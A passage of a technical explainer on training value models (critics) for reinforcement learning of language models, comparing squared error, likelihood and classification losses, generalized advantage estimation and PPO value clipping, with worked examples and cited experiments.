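# Loss functions for training value models: regression, classification and ranking

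## What a value model predicts

Reinforcement learning improves a language model by letting it attempt tasks and making the choices behind the better attempts more likely. Each attempt is usually scored only at the end, after hundreds or thousands of small choices, so the training algorithm needs a way to decide which choices deserve credit. One way is to use a value model, a second neural network that reads a partly finished attempt and predicts how well it will turn out. In most systems, the value model is a copy of the language model with a new output layer. It learns by reducing a loss, which measures how far its predictions are from the targets in its training data. Several losses work, and researchers disagree about which to use.

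### Policy, prefix and return

The model being trained is called the policy. It writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, choosing each token based on the prompt and everything it has written so far. That preceding text is the prefix, known in reinforcement learning as the state, $s_t$. The next token is the action, $a_t$. Each action may bring a reward $r_t$, and the return $G_t$ is the total reward from point $t$ to the end. Textbooks usually multiply later rewards by a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that language-model training nearly always sets $\gamma$ to 1 because the reward is for the whole response, and there is no good reason to count some of its tokens for less.

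Much current training is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reserves the strict sense of the term for training in which an automatic checker, such as a unit test or a comparison with the known answer, supplies the reward. The reward is usually 0 at every token except the last, where it is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the return from any prefix is also 1 or 0. In training on human preferences, designers often subtract a small penalty at each token for drifting from the starting model, and the return can then be any number.

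The value of a prefix is the average return over all the ways the policy might continue from it:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,G_t \mid s_t = s\,\right]$$

When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, this average is the probability of ending up with a correct answer. Suppose the policy has half written a solution to a maths problem and would reach the correct answer from that point one time in four. The value of the half-written solution is then 0.25. This value depends on the policy as well as the text, since a stronger policy might complete the same text correctly nine times in ten. Training changes the policy, so the correct values change while the value model is still learning them.

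Values can also change abruptly within a response. *TPPO* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) sampled many continuations from successive points in worked solutions. In one solution, the false claim "The only solution is x=0" lowered the probability of success by 0.992. Sampling can estimate the true value to any desired accuracy, but it takes a lot of compute. *TPPO* ran about 5.9 million continuations to check roughly 5,100 responses at nine points each. A value model instead makes one prediction per token, which may be wrong.

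### From value to advantage

Policy training does not use the value directly. It uses the advantage, which compares one action with what the policy usually does from the same prefix:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

Here $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the average return after the policy takes action $a$ at $s$. Training makes an action more likely when its estimated advantage is positive and less likely when it is negative, and a larger advantage in either direction produces a stronger update. Since $Q^{\pi}$ isn't known exactly, the simplest estimate replaces it with the observed return and subtracts the value model's prediction: $\hat{A}_t = G_t - V(s_t)$.

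If the value model correctly outputs 0.25 for the half-written solution, a success gets an advantage of +0.75 and a failure gets -0.25. Four typical attempts include one success and three failures, so their advantages sum to zero. They should, because each advantage is measured against the policy's own average result.

If the value model instead outputs 0.6, a success gets an advantage of only +0.4 and a failure gets -0.6. The policy still moves in the right direction on average, because subtracting any number that depends only on the prefix leaves the expected gradient unchanged. But training uses a limited number of samples, and these are now noisier. The mean squared advantage rises from 0.1875 to 0.31, and each rare success gets a smaller weight than each failure.

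Something similar happens in real training runs. *Start Classifying* (2026) reports results from 64 attempts per problem on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, using a value model trained with squared error. The average advantage was -0.597 for failed attempts and +0.227 for successful ones. A correct value model can also produce advantages of unequal size, as the correct value of 0.25 does, but it would give failures 2.6 times the weight of successes only if roughly 72 percent of attempts succeeded. The trained policy succeeded on about 34 percent of its AIME 2024 attempts. The comparison is rough because the measurement left out problems that the policy always or never solved, but it suggests that the value model was too optimistic.

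Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the algorithm in which most of the value models in question work, and it normally trains one, under the name of critic, alongside the policy. Its policy update is deliberately cautious. For each token it takes the ratio $\rho_t$ of the token's probability under the updated policy to its probability under the policy that wrote it, and maximizes

$$\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)$$

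With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, once an update has made a good token 20 percent more likely, pushing it further gains nothing.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) works without a critic. The policy writes several responses to the same prompt, and GRPO subtracts their average reward from the reward of each one. If one response in four is right, the advantages before rescaling are again +0.75 for the right response and -0.25 for the others, but every token in a response gets the same advantage. Besta and colleagues note that recent reasoning systems often use this approach, mostly because dropping the critic saves memory. They say PPO remains in use partly because it gives finer credit to individual tokens.

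### Generalized advantage estimation

Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, described the estimator that PPO usually relies on, and tried it on simulated walking robots. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) starts from the temporal-difference (TD) residual, the change in prospects over a single step:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

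It then adds up the residuals from the current step to the end, and shrinks the later ones by a factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

Suppose the policy adds a good step to the half-written solution, raising the chance of success from 0.25 to 0.5, and then gets the ending wrong. For simplicity, we treat the step and the ending as one action each. With $\gamma = 1$ and a correct critic, the good step has a residual of +0.25 and the ending has a residual of -0.5. At $\lambda = 1$, the sum for the good step is -0.25, which is the observed return minus the value, so the step is penalized for the wrong ending. At $\lambda = 0$, the sum is only the step's own residual, +0.25. At $\lambda = 0.95$, it is -0.225.

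The small $\lambda$ setting looks better here because the critic's estimate was accurate. Had it output 0.1 for the improved prefix instead of 0.5, the residual would have been -0.15, and training would have discouraged a step that doubled the chance of success. More samples would not fix this error. According to Schulman and colleagues, $\lambda = 1$ introduces no bias however poor the value function is, but it is noisy. Setting $\lambda$ below 1 reduces the noise and introduces bias only when the value function is inaccurate.

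Response length also matters when choosing $\lambda$. Lambert gives 0.95 as a common default for language models, but at that setting the final token's residual, which contains the reward, has a weight of about 0.6 percent in the advantage of a token 100 places earlier. *Start Classifying* uses $\lambda = 1$ for the policy, which worked best in its experiments. Even at that setting, a critic distinguishes between tokens that share the same final reward, because the advantages of two neighbouring tokens differ by exactly the change in predicted value between them, as Wang and colleagues point out.

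### Two kinds of training target

The critic needs its own training targets. A Monte Carlo target is the return that the attempt earned. Under RLVR, every prefix of a correct response gets a target of 1, including prefixes from which success was unlikely, and every prefix of a wrong response gets 0. Each target is a noisy estimate of the prefix's value. If four continuations of the half-written solution gave targets of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the critic would have to predict their average, 0.25. In practice, a long prefix rarely occurs twice, so the critic must pool evidence across similar prefixes.

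A bootstrapped target depends partly on the critic's own earlier predictions. The usual method adds the GAE advantage back to the old value, $y_t = \hat{A}_t + V(s_t)$. In the failed attempt above, $\lambda = 0$ gives the half-written solution a target of 0.5, which is the critic's prediction for the next prefix, and $\lambda = 0.95$ gives 0.025. At $\lambda = 1$ the predictions cancel and the target is the plain return, 0. Bootstrapping makes the targets less noisy but feeds the critic's errors back into its training. It also affects the choice of loss, because Monte Carlo targets under RLVR are binary while bootstrapped ones are fractions. The policy and the critic can use different values of $\lambda$. Wang and colleagues, for example, varied it for the policy's advantages but kept it at 1 for the critic's targets.

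### Value models, reward models and step scorers

Reward models and step scorers also score a language model's output. A reward model scores a finished response, and in preference training that score is the reward. A step scorer, or process reward model, scores each step in a chain of reasoning. Lambert observes that its labels record whether each step is correct, which does not necessarily show whether the solution is on the right path.

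If the latest line of the half-written solution is valid algebra that leads nowhere, a step scorer should rate the line highly, while the value drops. If the line contains a mistake that the policy nearly always catches and corrects, the step scorer should give it a low score, but the value hardly changes. A reward model for finished responses has no well-defined score for a partial solution.

People confuse the three largely because each is typically a language model with a small output layer that produces a score. The outcome reward model is the hardest to tell apart from a critic, because it predicts at every token whether the final answer will be right. Lambert distinguishes the two by their training data. Outcome reward models learn from a fixed set of labelled responses, while critics learn from fresh responses by the policy in training. Under RLVR with Monte Carlo targets, this is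 nearly the only difference, so an outcome reward model that kept learning from the current policy's responses would have the same targets as a critic.

### How to tell whether the predictions are good

A value model is calibrated if its predicted success rates match the observed ones. For example, a model that outputs 0.6 for each of 100 prefixes is calibrated on them if 60 end in success. If only 25 do, its predictions are too high by 0.35.

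Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of such gaps across groups of predictions, weighted by group size. Each group's gap is the absolute difference between its average prediction and its success rate. If we add to those 100 prefixes another 300 for which the model outputs 0.1 and of which 30 succeed, the gaps are 0.35 and 0, and the ECE is 0.0875.

A value model can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) without distinguishing prefixes that will succeed from those that will fail. For example, if half of all prefixes are certain to succeed and the other half are certain to fail, a model that outputs 0.5 for every prefix has an ECE of zero.

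The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, so it penalizes the model that always outputs 0.5, which scores 0.25 where a perfect model scores 0. On the half-written solution, a prediction of 0.25 scores 0.1875 on average and a prediction of 0.6 scores 0.31. These equal the mean squared advantages from before because, with a right-or-wrong reward and $\lambda = 1$, the advantage is the prediction error. Even the correct prediction scores above 0 here because the outcome is uncertain.

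A proper scoring rule is a loss whose average is lowest when the prediction equals the true probability. Squared error and logarithmic loss are both proper. For the half-written solution, which has a 0.25 probability of success, logarithmic loss averages 0.56 at a prediction of 0.25 and 0.81 at 0.6. Absolute error is not proper, because it averages 0.375 at the correct prediction and 0.25 at a prediction of zero. A model trained on it would learn to predict zero for every prefix that fails more often than it succeeds.

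### The rival losses

Two proper losses share the same ideal prediction but can still train a real network to make different predictions. Squared error, the standard choice in PPO, trains the critic to predict the expected return, whether the targets are outcomes or fractions, and is often combined with a clip on how far each prediction may move. The Bernoulli likelihood treats success as a yes-or-no event and trains the critic to predict its probability. A third approach, used in *Start Classifying*, divides the range of values into bins, trains the critic to classify, and takes the mean of the predicted distribution as the value. Distributional critics aim to learn the whole distribution of possible returns, and some methods use more of it than the mean. Ranking losses only train the critic to score better prefixes above worse ones, so a score of 0.25 can no longer be read as a probability.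 Some researchers hold that the loss matters less than other choices. For example, Wang and colleagues improved PPO by replacing squared error with the Bernoulli likelihood, and improved it further by having the critic build each prediction as a running total along the text.

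## The case for squared error

Squared error, PPO's usual critic loss, is $(v-G)^2$ when the critic outputs $v$ for a prefix and the attempt then earns a return of $G$. To find the best output, we average this loss over all the ways the policy might continue from the prefix $s$. Writing $v-G$ as $(v-V(s)) + (V(s)-G)$ and expanding the square gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(v-G)^2 \mid s\right] = (v-V(s))^2 + \mathrm{Var}(G \mid s)$$

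The cross term disappears because $G$ averages to $V(s)$. The critic can't affect the variance term, so the loss is lowest when $v = V(s)$, the mean return from that prefix. For the half-written solution, the variance term is 0.1875, which was the loss for the correct prediction.

Squared error fits the mean return, which is what PPO's advantage needs, whatever the shape of the distribution. If a quarter of the returns are 1 and the rest are 0, the value model should predict 0.25, even though no single return has that value. *Start Classifying* argues for a different loss but accepts this point, and attributes squared error's problems to optimization and calibration.

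Noisy targets don't move the minimum either. The gradient for one attempt is $2(v-G)$, which averages to $2(v-V(s))$, so a critic can learn from raw outcomes given enough of them. Bootstrapped targets lack this guarantee because their average may differ from $V(s)$. The convergence theorem in *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) covers critics trained on Monte Carlo returns. Extending it to bootstrapped targets would require an additional bound on the target error.

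If squared error has the right minimum, a bad critic must have another cause. The case for squared error is that most failures blamed on it come from biased targets, outputs outside the range of possible returns, or a bad starting point. The main evidence is a series of fixes that made PPO work on long reasoning tasks without changing the loss.

### Initialization and the two lambdas

In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on competition mathematics. With ordinary PPO, its responses became much shorter soon after training began, and its accuracy fell. They traced this to the common practice of initialising the critic as a copy of a reward model. A reward model, which learns only from finished responses, tends to give unfinished text a low score. Used as values, these scores rise as the response goes on,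 and each rise produces a positive residual. GAE adds up these residuals, so the earliest tokens got the largest advantages regardless of their content. The policy came to favour early tokens, and long chains of reasoning disappeared.

Yuan and colleagues' first fix is value pretraining. They froze the policy, had it generate responses, and trained the critic on the observed returns before training the policy. The right amount of pretraining was hard to predict. After 100 steps of policy training, AIME accuracy was 20.6 percent with 50 steps of pretraining, 30.1 percent with 100 and 25.1 percent with 150. They suggest that 150 steps caused overfitting.

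The other repair gives the policy and the critic separate values of $\lambda$. When $\lambda = 0.95$, the final reward has almost no effect on the targets for early tokens in a long response. Yuan and colleagues therefore trained the critic on Monte Carlo targets ($\lambda = 1$) and kept 0.95 for the policy to reduce noise. The two repairs together raised AIME accuracy from 5.6 percent to 41.9 percent, compared with 35.8 percent for GRPO.

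Pretraining without separate lambdas reached 29.4 percent. Both lambdas were probably 1 in that run, since the paper lists identical AIME scores for a run with those settings. If so, the other 12.5 points come from lowering the policy's $\lambda$, and the comparison does not show how much the critic's Monte Carlo targets helped.

Yuan and colleagues infer that squared error tolerates noisy targets better than the policy's loss does. That fits the algebra above, although they did not try another critic loss.

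*VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) kept both repairs and made the policy's $\lambda$ depend on the length $l$ of the response:

$$\lambda_{\text{policy}} = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha l}$$

With their setting of $\alpha = 0.05$, a 400-token response gets the usual $\lambda$ of 0.95 and a 10,000-token response gets 0.998. Each advantage then depends on changes in value over roughly the next $\alpha l$ tokens, or 5 percent of the response. The weight of the final residual in the first token's advantage is about $e^{-1/\alpha}$ at any length. For $\alpha = 0.05$ this is about two billionths, so the advantages of early tokens still depend almost entirely on the critic.

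The full recipe scored 60 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 5 percent for plain PPO and 50 percent for DAPO, a critic-free relative of GRPO. The score fell to 11 percent without value pretraining, 33 percent without separate lambdas, and 45 percent without length adaptation. Removing any one of the other four changes mattered less, leaving scores of 46 to 55 percent. None of the seven changes alters the critic's loss. PPO can therefore go from failure to a strong result without a new loss, though these results don't test whether a new loss would have helped further.

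### Best Practice Critic Optimization

Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, looked for the remaining sources of instability. They first trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 1,500 iterations on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve. A sound training method should bring the training reward close to 100 percent on these problems, so a failure indicates an optimization problem rather than a weak model or missing reward. They also tracked accuracy on AIME 2025 to detect overfitting.

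PPO failed the test even at $\lambda = 1$. Rewards rose and then collapsed because of the policy update. PPO limits the relative change in a token's probability, so a 20 percent limit lets a token with probability 0.001 gain only 0.0002, while one with probability 0.5 can gain 0.1. Qi and colleagues switched to DPPO, a variant that limits the absolute change, and training became stable. When they lowered $\lambda$ to 0.99, training became unstable again because the critic's errors now entered the advantages through bootstrapping. They kept this setting to stress-test the critic.

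The next fault was in the critic's output. Most critics end in a linear layer, which can produce any number, and theirs produced values well outside the range from 0 to 1. Such errors are especially damaging. At $\lambda = 1$, a prediction of 1.3 gives a correct response an advantage of -0.3, so training discourages it along with the wrong ones. Qi and colleagues passed the linear output $z$ through a scaled arctangent:

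$$V(s) = R_{\min} + (R_{\max}-R_{\min})\left(\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan z(s)\right)$$

For rewards of 0 and 1, an output of $z = 0$ becomes a value of 0.5, $z = 1$ becomes 0.75, and no finite $z$ reaches 0 or 1. With this change, the training reward approached 100 percent. Setting the critic's $\lambda$ to 1, as Yuan and colleagues had done, made training faster and steadier.

They then removed advantage normalization, the common practice of subtracting the batch's mean advantage and dividing by its standard deviation. Suppose the policy succeeds 99 percent of the time and the critic correctly outputs 0.99. A success then has an advantage of +0.01 and a failure has -0.99. The standard deviation is about 0.1, so normalization makes both advantages about ten times larger, and the policy keeps receiving large updates when it has almost nothing left to learn. Without normalization, the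 training reward was about the same and accuracy on AIME 2025 was better.

The last change was length-adaptive GAE with $\alpha = 0.4$, which gives the final residual a weight of about 8 percent in the first token's advantage. Showing the critic the reference answer, which the policy never sees, sped up learning but led to earlier overfitting on the small problem set.

The larger experiments are more informative about the critic's output, because the baseline already used Monte Carlo targets and length-adaptive GAE and differed from the new recipe only in its unbounded output and normalized advantages. On about 40,300 problems, with the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, the new recipe outperformed both this baseline and a group-based method that sampled 16 responses per problem. Removing the bound from a version whose critic saw the answers slowed learning and lowered AIME accuracy, while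 restoring normalization made only a modest difference. In these larger experiments, showing the critic the answers did help.

Qi and colleagues also trained two versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion for each token. On one version, the critic baseline stopped improving on AIME 2025 after 100 steps. The new recipe beat that baseline on both versions. It also beat the group-based method on one version and roughly matched it on the other.

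They acknowledge that the evidence covers only mathematics and rewards from a model that grades against a rubric, and that the bound requires a known reward range. They also acknowledge that the comparisons gave each method the same number of attempts but did not count the extra computation and memory needed to train a critic.

These results also complicate comparisons between losses. A critic that outputs a probability or a mean over bins has a bounded output. If it outperforms a critic trained with squared error and an unbounded linear output, as in *Start Classifying*, part of the gain may come from the bound.

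### How explained variance can mislead

Researchers often monitor a critic by its explained variance, the share of the variation in the targets that its predictions account for:

$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat{G} - V)}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat{G})}$$

Here $\hat{G}$ is the training target. An explained variance near 1 normally means a close fit. In the test on 1,460 problems, it rose quickly towards 1 while policy training remained unstable, because the target was bootstrapped with $\lambda = 0.99$ and so contained the critic's own earlier predictions.

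Suppose, as an extreme case, that a critic outputs 0.2 at every token of half the responses and 0.8 at every token of the rest, and both halves succeed 50 percent of the time, so the critic has learned nothing useful. Its predictions never change within a response, so every residual is zero except the last one. The bootstrapped target for a token $k$ places before the end is then $V + 0.99^k(G-V)$, where $V$ is the prediction and $G$ is the observed return. A thousand tokens before the end, this target almost equals the prediction. Over long responses, the critic's explained variance is therefore close to 1 when measured against the bootstrapped targets. Measured against the observed returns, it is -0.36, which is worse than predicting 0.5 everywhere.

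Even a perfect critic's explained variance is usually well below 1 when measured against observed returns. If half the prefixes have a true value of 0.25 and half have 0.75, the best possible score is 0.25, because the rest of the variation is chance. Explained variance also ignores constant errors, so a critic that is always 0.35 too high gets the same score as it would without that error. It is more useful for comparing critics on similar data than as an absolute grade.

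In *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026), the policy may change while an attempt is still under way, so the critic has to keep up. After about 400 steps, two critic updates per policy update gave clearly higher explained variance, measured against actual returns, than one. The second update also raised AIME 2025 accuracy from 95.0 to 97.3 percent. Hou and colleagues also used Monte Carlo targets, extra value pretraining and length-adaptive GAE with $\alpha = 1.5$, and applied the method in training GLM-5.2, a model with 750 billion parameters. *VAPO*'s recipe, run unchanged in their smaller experiments, collapsed after about 90 steps. They attribute the collapse to its handling of attempts from outdated policies, which is again separate from the critic's loss.

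### Outliers and reward scale

Large errors dominate squared error, which is a common complaint about it. An error of 50 contributes 2,500 times as much loss as an error of 1 and has 50 times the gradient. This hardly matters when rewards are 0 or 1 and the model's output is bounded to the same range, because no error can exceed 1. It matters more when returns have a wide range, as when an agent earns a point for each test its program passes.

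Losses that are less sensitive to outliers can undervalue rare successes. Absolute error would give a value of 0 to a task that returns 100 once in a hundred attempts and nothing otherwise, although that rare return is the only reason to attempt the task. PPO's clipped value loss instead limits how far each prediction can move in an update.

The scale of the rewards also matters. Multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies the loss by 100 and its gradient by 10, so the learning rate may need to change. Optimizers such as Adam, which divide each gradient by a running estimate of its size, largely cancel a constant factor but not a scale that keeps changing. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter agent to work in a Linux terminal and rewarded it by the number of checks it passed. They kept the reward scale fixed throughout the run so that the critic's targets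 would stay comparable from step to step. They also warmed up the critic first and gave it a learning rate 30 times the policy's. The share of Terminal-Bench 2.1 tasks the agent solved rose from 49.4 percent to 64.0 percent.

### Saturation

Bounding the output has a price, which is that the gradient can vanish near the ends of the range. For rewards of 0 and 1, the slope of the scaled arctangent at a prediction $V$ is $\sin^2(\pi V)/\pi$, so the gradient of the squared error with respect to the linear output is

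$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z}(V-G)^2 = 2(V-G)\,\frac{\sin^2(\pi V)}{\pi}$$

Suppose an attempt fails. If the critic predicted 0.5, the gradient is 0.32. If it predicted 0.99, the error is almost twice as large, but the gradient is only 0.0006. Training therefore corrects a confidently wrong critic very slowly. A linear output would have a gradient of 1.98 at that prediction.

Clipping predictions to between 0 and 1 would be worse, because the gradient outside that range would be exactly zero. *Double Horizon Model-Based Policy Optimization* (2025), which trains agents partly on simulated experience, clips the critic's predictions when using them to build targets, but not when training the policy, because clipping would remove the gradient that would bring them back into range.

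The best reply to the objection about saturation is that a well-initialized and pretrained critic should rarely be confidently wrong. An output layer that starts near $z = 0$ predicts about 0.5, where the slope is steepest, and value pretraining can correct large errors before they affect the policy. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, the bounded critic also learned better than the linear one, so saturation did less harm than out-of-range predictions. Saturation remains a problem for hard tasks with rare successes. If a critic outputs 0.01 for prefixes that succeed one time in ten, its average gradient is tiny and its predictions may stay too low for a long time. The Bernoulli likelihood avoids this when paired with a suitable output function, which is one of the main arguments for using it.

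### Flat predictions within a response

A more recent objection is that when every token in a response has the same target, the critic's predictions can stay nearly constant even as the true value changes. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, compared critics' predictions with success rates estimated from 128 to 256 continuations per prefix. The estimated success rates often rose or fell sharply within a response while the predictions barely moved. *Hista and Numca* (2026) similarly reports that PPO critics' estimates came close to the average reward for the prompt and gave little guidance about individual steps.

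Li and colleagues attribute part of the problem to squared error. For a response with $T$ tokens, predictions $v_t$, average prediction $\bar{v}$ and final reward $R$,

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}(v_t-R)^2 = (\bar{v}-R)^2 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}(v_t-\bar{v})^2$$

The last term is the variance of the predictions within the response, so the loss penalizes any change in the predicted value, even a correct one.

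This holds for a single response. Predicting the true value at every prefix still minimizes the average loss over all responses, as derived at the start. But because long prefixes seldom recur, the critic has little data to separate real changes in value from chance. Logarithmic loss is also convex, so it too gives varied predictions within a response a higher average loss than a constant prediction at their mean. Wang and colleagues trained critics with both losses on the same fixed policy and checked how often they got the direction of a change in value right. The critics were right 50.5 percent of the time with squared error and 50.7 percent with logarithmic loss, both close to guessing.

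Li and colleagues propose keeping squared error but applying it at only three positions in most responses, 30, 60 and 90 percent of the way through, with a fourth near the end of very long ones. Average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 37.6 to 45.6 percent for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 48.5 to 50.5 percent for an 8-billion-parameter one. Their explanation, that the change frees most predictions from the variance penalty, is less certain, because three randomly placed positions do the same yet gave 36.6 percent on the smaller model, slightly below ordinary PPO. The spacing of the positions, or how reliably they cover the later part of a response, seems to matter more than the penalty.

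## Value clipping in PPO

The paper that introduced PPO, *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), trains the critic with plain squared error, but OpenAI's own code uses a different loss. The code stores the critic's prediction for each state when it collects a batch. While the critic trains on that batch, the loss gives it nothing to gain from moving a prediction more than a set distance $\varepsilon_v$ towards its target. For an old prediction $v_{\text{old}}$, a new prediction $v$ and a target $y$, the loss is

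$$L = \max\left[(v-y)^2,\ (v_{\text{clip}}-y)^2\right], \qquad v_{\text{clip}} = \mathrm{clip}(v,\ v_{\text{old}}-\varepsilon_v,\ v_{\text{old}}+\varepsilon_v)$$

The clip leaves $v$ alone inside the allowed range and replaces it with the nearest edge outside.

A comment in OpenAI's code, reproduced in Lightrun's *IN PPO, clipping the value loss with max is OK?*, describes value clipping as "the same clipping-based trust region for the value function". A trust region is a neighbourhood of the old model in which an update is likely to be safe. PPO often trains on the same batch several times and limits how far the policy can move each time while still improving its objective. Value clipping extends this idea to the critic. Lambert, in *Lecture 4*, says it keeps the critic from jumping too far from its earlier predictions in one update. OpenDILab's *value clip*, which is teaching code, similarly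 describes it as preventing a state's value from changing too rapidly.

### When the gradient stops

Suppose the old prediction is 0.5, $\varepsilon_v$ is 0.2 and the attempt succeeds, so the target is 1. The allowed range is 0.3 to 0.7.

| New prediction | Squared error | Squared error after clipping | Loss | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | -0.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |
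| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.64 | -1.6 |
| 1.2 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 1.4 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.16 | +0.8 |

At 0.8, the prediction has moved towards the target and past the edge of the range. The clipped error is larger, so it becomes the loss. It is measured from the edge, 0.7, so small changes in the prediction don't affect it. The gradient is therefore zero, and the critic learns nothing more from this example until a later batch.

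A prediction of 0.2 has moved away from the target. Its unclipped error is larger than its clipped error, so the full gradient pulls the prediction back up. This is why the loss takes the larger error. If it took the smaller one, the prediction of 0.8 would keep moving and the prediction of 0.2 would be stuck.

*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) says the clipped term takes over only when the prediction has left the range on the target's side. More exactly, the gradient is zero when the prediction is between that edge of the range and the edge's mirror image on the far side of the target, which here means between 0.7 and 1.3. An overshoot to 1.2 is therefore not corrected, but an overshoot to 1.4 is. If the target is inside the range, the clip has no effect.

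The clip also makes the logged loss harder to interpret, because the loss can stay high even when the new prediction is close to the target. At a prediction of 0.99, the logged loss is still 0.09, where ordinary squared error would give 0.0001. Lambert notes that the clip won't interfere when the new prediction is already close to the target, which is reasonable only for the prediction itself, since it has little left to learn.

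### How much the clip limits the critic

Value clipping does not guarantee that predictions stay within the clip range. At the first update on a batch, the new prediction equals the old one, so the gradient is the same as without clipping, however large the error. A single big step can move the prediction well outside the range, and the clip then only removes the gradient that would move it further. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) made this argument about PPO's policy clip in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, and found that the largest probability ratios in their runs consistently exceeded the limit. The same reasoning applies to the critic, so the clip gives little protection against a single extreme target. Gradient clipping, which scales down any gradient above a set size, does limit the first step.

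The clip has no effect unless training makes several updates per batch, either by passing over the batch several times or by splitting it into minibatches. In asynchronous training, however, the clip can act too early. A stored prediction may be several critic updates old by the time its response is used, so the current prediction may be outside the clipping range before the first update.

The best argument for clipping is that it limits memorization. A large critic that trains on the same right-or-wrong outcomes many times can memorize which responses succeeded. With clipping, training would stop pushing a prediction of 0.5 once it reached about 0.7 or 0.3, instead of pushing it to 1 or 0.

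Clipping causes no lasting bias if the critic gives many similar prefixes the same prediction. The clipped loss, averaged over the prefixes' successes and failures, is lowest at the true value if that value is within the clipping range, and otherwise at the edge of the range nearest to it. The range moves with each batch, so the prediction eventually reaches the true value.

If the critic does memorize individual responses, though, clipping can introduce a bias, because it first limits the largest corrections, which come from the rarer outcome. For example, suppose the critic correctly predicts 0.25 for prefixes that succeed one time in four, and training on a batch would move each prediction halfway to its target. Each success would raise the prediction by 0.375 and each failure would lower it by 0.125, so with three failures per success the changes cancel. If clipping limits each change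 to 0.2, a success adds only 0.2, and the average change becomes -0.044. If each new batch starts from the average of the previous predictions, they settle at about 0.13, roughly half the true value. This is a milder form of the problem with absolute error, which also undervalues rare successes. The example assumes large changes per batch, which a critic with a small learning rate may never make.

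### Distance and reward scale

Value clipping slows a critic most when its initial predictions are far from the correct values. With rewards of 0 or 1 and a threshold of 0.2, a prediction takes about five batches to move from one end of the range to the other if the clip keeps each batch's change within the threshold. That is a small delay in a run of several hundred batches.

But the delay depends on the size of the rewards. As *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* points out, the policy's threshold limits a ratio, which has no units, while the critic's threshold is in units of value. Multiplying every reward by 10 therefore makes the same threshold ten times tighter relative to the values. If an agent earns a point for each of 100 tests its program passes, a critic that moves 0.2 per batch would need 500 batches to go from 0 to 100. A threshold of 1, on the other hand,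 has no effect on a critic whose outputs always lie between 0 and 1.

Even so, Engstrom and colleagues report that OpenAI's code used the same number, 0.2, for both thresholds. This choice has some justification because the code also divided rewards by a running standard deviation of the discounted return, which kept returns on a fairly stable scale. Using 0.2 without this reward scaling changes the effect of the clip.

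OpenAI's 2019 code for training on human preferences normalized the reward model's scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, according to Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023). The critic's output layer started with all its weights at zero, so every prediction began at the average score. On that scale, a clip range of 0.2 is a fifth of a standard deviation.

*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) reproduced a later OpenAI system that summarizes Reddit posts. It shifted the scores so that the reference summaries averaged 0, but did not rescale them. The largest reward model's scores had a standard deviation of 1.9 and ranged from about -3 to 12, and the value clip was again 0.2.

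Their critic also started as a copy of the reward model, which usually gives unfinished text a negative score. In one response from their smallest model, the score was -4.87 after the first token and 0.65 at the end. If the correct value after the first token is also about 0.65, the critic has to raise its prediction by 5.5, which takes 28 batches at 0.2 per batch. The whole run had about 1,950 batches, so the delay is under 2 percent of training. The delay is still a problem because predictions for unfinished text stay low during it, and such low predictions distorted the advantages in Yuan and colleagues' experiments. Value pretraining would remove most of the difference before policy training begins, provided it does not use the clip too.

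### Tests on simulated robots

The most careful tests of value clipping used small networks that control simulated robots. Engstrom and colleagues wanted to know how much of PPO's success came from details that its paper barely mentioned. They trained agents on two tasks, a humanoid and a two-legged walker, with every on/off combination of four such details: value clipping, reward scaling, network initialization, and a gradually falling learning rate. For each of the 16 combinations, they searched for the best learning rate and then compared five runs with different random seeds.

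Reward scaling, initialization and the falling learning rate each made a significant difference, and the best results needed all three. Value clipping was not among them. The experiment included every combination, so it tested clipping both with and without reward scaling.

Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues ran a larger test in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), which also appeared in 2021 as *What Matters for On-Policy Deep Actor-Critic Methods?*. For each of five robot tasks, they drew 4,000 random configurations and trained three agents with each. The value clip was either off or had a threshold of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 or 1.0. The learning rate, advantage estimator, number of parallel environments and choice between squared error and Huber loss also varied. Huber loss is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, so it too limits the influence of large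 errors.

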